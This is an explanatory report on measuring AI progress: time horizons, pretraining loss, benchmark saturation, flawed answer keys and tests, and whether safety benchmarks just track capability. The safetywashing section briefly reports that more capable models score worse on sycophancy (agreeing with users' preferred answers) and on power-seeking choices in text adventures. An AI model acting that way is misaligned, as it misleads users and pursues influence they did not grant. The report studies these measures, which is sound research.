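A model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 1 per doubling of task length should complete 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks. For an 80% chance of success, the exponential term must equal one quarter, which happens when the task is 1.39 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 120 / 2^1.39, or about 46 minutes. With a slope of 0.5 it would be about 18 minutes, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability.

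A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. When models succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be far from 50%. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people as new to the project as a freelancer would be, and an employee who knows the code might need much less time.

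The trend has been roughly exponential since 2019. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 196.5 days for the whole period, or growth of about 3.6 times a year, and at 130.8 days for models released since 2023, or almost sevenfold a year. Using its previous task set, METR had estimated 165.3 days for the period since 2023, so changing the tasks alone shortened that estimate by about a fifth.

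#### When models outgrow the tasks

METR can locate the 50% point only if it has tasks that a model often fails. By early 2026, few such tasks remained. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* counts 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

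With so few hard tasks, choices that once hardly mattered began to move the results. An analysis that METR published in March 2026 tried out several of them:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 to 9 hours |
| Use only private tasks | Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use other reasonable curves | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
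| Cap human task times at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in human task times | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, with 0–60% possible |

The first row is odd because counting more successes for the model lowers its 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallower and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours.

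The human times also contain large errors. METR found that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest times in such data are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

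In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new suite in November, which includes tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main results, citing the news site The Information. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a pace that would multiply it by ten in a year. If the new suite's estimates of human time are as rough as METR's earlier ones, the work-week figure could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

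METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon in hours would hide this gap because it covers only the kinds of task used to plot the curve.

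#### Criticisms of the time horizon

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is less sensitive to errors in human task times than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR assigned its fastest people to the hardest tasks, which could cause such an error.

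A stable doubling time also does not show that each doubling is the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a model crossing that range gains almost four doublings from a small improvement. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

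Extrapolations from the chart have drawn the sharpest criticism. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to an AI. It does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, because the estimates are not METR's own measurements and the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks.

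In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget in dollars at which human and AI effort achieve the same progress. An agent might improve a program faster than an engineer for the first $1,000 and then stall. If the engineer catches up at $5,000, the expenditure horizon is $5,000. The method suits open-ended optimisation, where no one can say when a task is finished, but it requires an estimate of how much progress people would make with each extra dollar.

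### Pretraining loss

The measures so far test finished models. Pretraining loss tests a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Testers give the model a text that it has not seen, note the probability that it assigned to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

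loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the actual next token)

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, its loss would be (0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.07. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's abilities draw on this skill at prediction, and that developers should adopt it as a shared measure. The post also published the company's record since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The table's values come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token.

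| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These differences in loss look small next to the changes in what the models can do, and nobody could have predicted from the loss alone which abilities would appear at which level.

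In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier pace and would take one year at the later pace. The exact ratio is uncertain because there are so few models. Different fits give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

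The change of pace may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and used the research it had accumulated and the computing power that had become available. If so, the slow period is as unusual as the fast one. METR's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, as described by Techkoll, offers some support. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but with a less distinct break, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

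Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes current models useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. On that index, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

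Comparisons between companies are harder still. Loss is an average per token, and companies cut text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model that uses them can have a higher loss per token and still predict the whole text equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how text was cut into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If so, part of the flat stretch before 2026 could be an artefact.

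Differences in training data distort loss as they distort benchmark rankings. When models are compared by loss on one fixed text, a closer match between training and test data can look like a general improvement. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) therefore used ten easy benchmarks instead of loss to compare small models built with the methods and data of different years. It found that between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

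Pachocki also wants companies to agree not to push loss past set limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Goodhart's law would apply to such a limit. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that laboratories would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which would raise capability without crossing the limit.

### The cost of a fixed score

The price of reaching a fixed score can show progress even after the best models have saturated a benchmark. The analyst chooses a score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date and calculates the average yearly fall:

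yearly fall = (old cost / new cost)^(1 / years between them)

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test and the score. The cost of scoring 75% on PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents under 18 months later, a 750-fold drop, equivalent to more than 80-fold a year.

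Dollars are easy to understand and to compare across years. The calculation assumes that equal scores mean equal ability, but training on the test task can make the cost of reaching a score fall faster than the cost of the ability itself. Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits. The price of the best available model can rise even as last year's ability gets cheaper, so a buyer who always wants the leading model doesn't benefit from waiting.

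### Comparisons across years and disagreements about pace

| Measure | Unit | Comparable across years? | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rating | Chance of winning a vote, for gaps only | Through older models that stay in the pool | Shows only gains over rivals |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Weighted average score | Within one version | Restarts when the tests change |
| ECI | None | Yes, through overlapping benchmarks | About 13 points a year to March 2026 |
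| Time horizon | Human working time | Yes, on the same or carefully linked tasks | Doubles about every 3.6 months |
| Pretraining loss | Average log-probability per token | On the same text and with the same tokens | OpenAI: falls 0.156 a year since February 2026 |
| Cost of a fixed score | Dollars | Yes, while the test stays valid | Falls about 13-fold a year |

The clearest mismatch is between loss and the measures of finished models. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the company's models improved greatly on benchmarks. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own composite index shows a matching change in trend. Techkoll summarises a hypothesis from three METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores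 while loss stays the same. On this hypothesis, OpenAI's gains may have come mainly from reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining since then.

Record scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. A second acceleration has since appeared at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's results on AECI, the company's version of the index, have improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

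In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a simpler reading, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two. On this reading, the 2024 break was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then held most of the records, and Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may have got its large gain from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, in which case the second acceleration is not evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The public scores fit this reading at least as well as they fit METR's.

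The ECI and the time horizon both show rapid progress, but they are not fully independent. Both rely on tasks that a computer can score, which are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found one in all but an index based on a newer version of WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. How fast AI appears to be improving therefore depends partly on how closely the tests resemble what developers train their models to do.

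## What audits of capability benchmarks find

Composite indices and state-of-the-art claims depend on the quality of the underlying benchmarks, so several research groups have studied the benchmarks themselves. Some read hundreds of benchmark papers to see how their authors chose tasks and scored answers, while others checked the questions in a single benchmark one by one.

### How researchers design benchmarks

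*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a first screening by GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. For each benchmark, the reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about what it measured, where its tasks came from, how its authors scored answers and what they concluded.

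| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Choose at least some tasks to cover a defined range | 55.2% |
| Choose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Report uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Give evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested ideas such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

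At least 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means choosing tasks that are readily available, and 12.3% relied on it alone. This can bias a test unintentionally. For example, the American mathematics contest AIME bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

The low share for statistical tests matters most for leaderboards, where a one-point lead may be luck.

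These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement after correcting for chance averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. The percentages are also indirect evidence of validity because they describe what authors wrote, and a team may choose its tasks well without explaining how. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it weights obscure and famous benchmarks equally.

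Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Names informal reasoning, but does not separate it from reading comprehension |
| Measure only that | Its authors gave their own model a calculator, but did not make this part of the benchmark |
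| Choose representative tasks | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions of questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All questions are new |
| Prepare for contamination | No questions held back, and models later did much worse on similar new ones |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample, with results from several runs |
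| Analyse errors | None in the original paper |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Compares itself with earlier mathematics sets, but not with logical reasoning in general |

### Why benchmarks saturate

Even a well-designed benchmark can stop being useful as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, using 14 properties such as age, size and language. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but still far below that limit, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may make the scores diverge again.

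Their saturation index compares the best score with the fifth-best:

gap = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−gap²)

An index near 1 means that the top five scores are almost the same, given the uncertainty. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so the gap is about 0.3 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the gap between first and fifth was 11.4 points at the time, and the index was 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 as the threshold for high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

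The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. The usual formula divides the variance by the number of questions, but they divided it by the square root of that number to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the standard error for MATH-500 falls to 0.7 points and its saturation index to 0.14, which the study would class as low. Across all 60 benchmarks, switching to the usual formula left the saturation ranking much the same, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same class out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

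The index also does not measure whether scores are near a ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. By the researchers' own definition, LiveBench may have stagnated rather than saturated.

| Property | Association with saturation | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Rises from 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old to 54.5% of those over five | The trend alone is not statistically significant |
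| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks are less saturated | The number of questions is part of the index |
| Expert curation | Less saturated than others of similar age | The groups differ in age |
| Private test data | No clear difference | Only four benchmarks are private |
| Open-ended answers | No clear difference | Covers many kinds of task |
| Several languages | Less saturated | These benchmarks are 16 months younger on average |

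Among common safeguards, only expert curation seemed to delay saturation. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, remained unsaturated after years of use. Experts may write questions that are harder to answer by spotting patterns, but the size of the effect is uncertain because expert-curated benchmarks differ in age from the others.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping test data private does not prevent saturation, but four private benchmarks are too few to settle this. If each had an even chance of being saturated, there would be about a 6% chance that none of them were, so even that result would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Still, there is a good theoretical reason to expect privacy to have a limited effect, because it protects against contamination, but models can also saturate a private test by getting better at the task.

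A valid benchmark has served its purpose once the top models have mastered its task, so saturation can be a good sign. But scores can also level off because of errors in the answer key.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, published a check of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. One of its agents searched the scientific literature, and independent experts reviewed answers. Published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the evidence supported about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

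One disputed question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, as quoted by the pseudonymous commenter Metacelsus in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which decay in about a millisecond, and chemists expect it to be solid at room temperature.

HLE's method of selecting questions probably contributed to the errors. Questions were accepted only if leading models failed them, but a correct answer also counts as a failure when the answer key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. If models miss 15% of the sound questions and 95% of those with wrong keys, about 143 sound questions and 48 with wrong keys will pass this filter. The share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 25% before anyone reviews the questions.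 The overall pass rate in this example is 19%, close to HLE's own.

The human reviewers who were supposed to catch such errors spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. Contributors also competed for prizes, which Scale Labs lists as $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

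The 29% figure covers only two subjects, and FutureHouse had an interest in showing that its agent could find errors. But the exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, also found problems. They later reported that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset, or 25% by a stricter count. Mathematics answers are often easier to verify, so the error rate for the whole exam may be lower.

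FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. The later HLE-Diamond contains 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, and makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's current index.

### How wrong answer keys change scores and rankings

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 10% of the answer keys are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score 90%. More generally:

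reported score = 0.9 × accuracy on sound questions + 0.1 × share of wrong keys matched

A model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the question's author or by memorising the published answers. Model A in the table is better than model B, but B matches 30 of the wrong keys and A matches none.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 900 sound questions | 855 (95%) | 837 (93%) |
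| Matches with the 100 wrong keys | 0 | 30 |
| Reported score | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| Score with correct keys | 95.0% | At most 90.7% |

The last row holds if A is also right on 95 of the 100 questions with wrong keys. B can be right on at most 70 of them, because it gave the wrong official answer to the other 30. B's true score is therefore at least 4.3 points below A's, although its reported score is 1.2 points higher.

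Much less than this can change the order of closely ranked models. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on HLE and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, a gap of 15 answers on 2,500 questions. If 250 of the answer keys were wrong, Fable 5 could gain its whole lead by matching 15 more of them than Opus 5. An 11-point lead could not arise this way, because matching all 250 would add only ten points.

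### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of answer keys, but the tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a description of a real software problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it. The model must write its own fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 of these problems and published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this version became a standard part of model announcements.

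In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

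Auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the problem description, so a working fix that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

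These percentages imply that about 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. In that case, flawed tests could explain most of the apparent slowdown. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it would have missed many cases where the tests wrongly pass a bad fix.

Some models passed problems that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled an option that the hidden tests required and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem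 when given only the problem's ID.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark is therefore less certain than its findings about the tests. Epoch AI, which produces the ECI, has reached a similar overall verdict and now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

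OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

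Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The record of 80.3% corresponds to 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. At least 56 passes by the first count, or 105 by the second, must have come from broken tasks. That is about 8 or 14 points of the score. Some of those tasks had tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. In others, models may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out.

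### Whether a finite test can measure general ability

Some critics object to what benchmarks are meant to measure, and correcting answer keys and tests would not answer that objection. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure a general ability such as language understanding. They compare such benchmarks to a museum that Grover visits in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, but Grover finds an arbitrary set of rooms, including one for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

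Their argument rests largely on how researchers choose tasks. A benchmark that measured a general ability would draw its tasks from a theory of what that ability includes. The tasks in GLUE, a 2018 benchmark for "general language understanding", instead came from 30 proposals that its creators gathered from colleagues and narrowed down partly by practical matters such as licensing and file formats. The final tasks did not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, and largely left out how context changes meaning.

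Datasets also reflect where and when they were made. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, and roughly 1% each from China and India. A search for "wedding" or "spice" in Hindi would have produced very different images. Raji and colleagues think that adding more tasks or pictures cannot solve the problem.

The argument is too strong if it relies only on benchmarks being finite. A poll of 1,000 voters is also finite, but it can support a good estimate for a whole country because pollsters know who the voters are and can choose among them at random. Nobody has a comparable list of all the tasks that involve understanding language, or knows how much weight each should have. This part of the argument is more convincing, and the finding by Bean and colleagues that only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling suggests that the problem extends well beyond GLUE and ImageNet.

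Much of this objection does not apply to Hardt's defence of benchmarks as rankings, since a test can identify the better of two models without measuring any general trait. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing systems on well-defined tasks, but they object to the larger claim that companies and researchers often attach to the result. In 2021 Microsoft called a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, "an important milestone toward general AI", a claim that a ranking cannot support.

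Another reply is that researchers can test statistically whether several benchmarks measure the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should differ from the results of tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A simple model of this kind is:

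benchmark score = weight × shared ability + factors specific to that benchmark

Suppose scores on several mathematics tests correlate at 0.8 with one another but only at 0.4 with scores on reading tests. The mathematics tests then probably share something that the reading tests do not. If all the correlations were 0.8, the tests would give little evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

Correlations between scores on different benchmarks are a better basis for a claim about ability than one benchmark's name. But scores can also rise together because developers train on similar material for all the tests. The correlations cover only tasks that someone has made into a benchmark, so they provide little evidence about other tasks.

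Benchmark errors can be corrected, and AI agents are making the checks cheaper. This is a good reply to complaints about wrong answer keys, although SWE-bench Verified was itself a corrected benchmark and its recommended replacement also had flaws. It is a weaker reply to Raji and colleagues, because even an error-free GLUE would still consist of the tasks its creators happened to choose. A narrower claim about what a benchmark measures is easier to defend. Bean and colleagues, for example, judge GSM8K to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics but find its link to logical reasoning in general much less clear.

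## Whether safety and alignment scores measure more than capability

A safety test should measure something that a test of general ability does not. If the most capable models always score highest on it, a company can raise its safety score just by training a larger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared common safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that scores on about half of the benchmarks closely tracked general capability. The term means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

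### How to correlate safety with capability

Ren and colleagues began by giving each model a single capability score. They collected results on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and rescaled each one to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. This sum, the first principal component, is the capability score:

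capability score = weight 1 × rescaled score on benchmark 1 + … + weight 12 × rescaled score on benchmark 12

The squares of the weights add up to 1. With only two benchmarks whose scores tended to rise together, each weight would be 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. The scores of the chat models listed in the study range from −7.56 for the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct.

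The component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks across 26 chat models. This is about what one would expect, given that the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.675. If every pair correlated at exactly that level, the component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70%, of the variation.

The next step was to correlate the capability score with each safety benchmark, after reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. The study used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models. Without ties, the formula is:

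correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models. Take five models and two safety tests, with rank 1 as the best:

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Fifth | 5 | 4 | 1 |

On test A the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. On test B they add up to 36, so the correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. A company that only scaled up its models would probably look safer on test A and more dangerous on test B.

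### Which safety benchmarks track capability

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
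| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues use the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, as their example of a high correlation, at 81.5%. They treat anything below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks' average correlation with one another, 67.5%, is another possible yardstick, but it is slightly too low because a combined score is less noisy than any one test. A thirteenth test that correlated at 67.5% with each of the other 12 would correlate at about 81% with their combined score. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore behave almost exactly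 like additional capability benchmarks, while Arena does so less clearly.

The study also correlated each safety benchmark with the computing power used in training, and most of the strong correlations were similar. TruthfulQA's correlation, for instance, was 83.1%.

The results roughly follow the distinction between capability and propensity. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, which is a kind of knowledge. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model does when it has a choice, and more capable models did worse on both. Ren and colleagues suggest this explanation but warn against relying on it without measurement, because researchers had often drawn wrong conclusions about other benchmarks from plausible arguments.

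Tests of resistance to attack vary in how closely they correlate with capability. ANLI, a set of reading problems chosen because they fooled older models, had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks had a weakly negative one. Researchers had defended both kinds of test with much the same argument, that worst-case performance differs from average performance. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading sentences to tasks from GLUE, had a 65.5% correlation with capability, compared with 61.7% for the original tasks, so the attacks hardly changed what the test measured.

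Even two halves of one benchmark can measure different things. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages. In one half, the passages are ambiguous, and scores correlated with capability at −37.3%. In the other half, the passages give enough information to answer the question, and the correlation was 76.8%. BBQ includes the second half as a reading test for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety metric.

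WMDP has the strongest correlation in the table, and it is negative. A model with more knowledge of biology will usually have more knowledge that could help with a weapon, so scaling up makes its WMDP score worse. Developers therefore can't present a gain in general capability as progress on this test. But a weak model can also get an excellent score, so WMDP is most useful for checking whether a method removes dangerous knowledge while leaving the rest intact.

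### Two ways to measure calibration

The choice of formula can determine whether a safety metric largely measures capability. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, in two ways and compared each with accuracy on the same questions. On MMLU, RMS calibration error, which Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) uses, had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, had a 95.5% correlation. For image models on ImageNet, the correlations were 15.2% for RMS calibration error and 98.5% for the Brier score.

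The reason is that the Brier score has two parts. In a simple version that looks only at the answer a model chooses:

Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + average of *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the model's accuracy at each level of stated confidence. The second part, called refinement, shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
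|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Stated confidence | Always 80% | Always 60% | 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest |
| Accuracy at each confidence level | 90% | 60% | 90% and 30% |
| RMS calibration error | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Refinement | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

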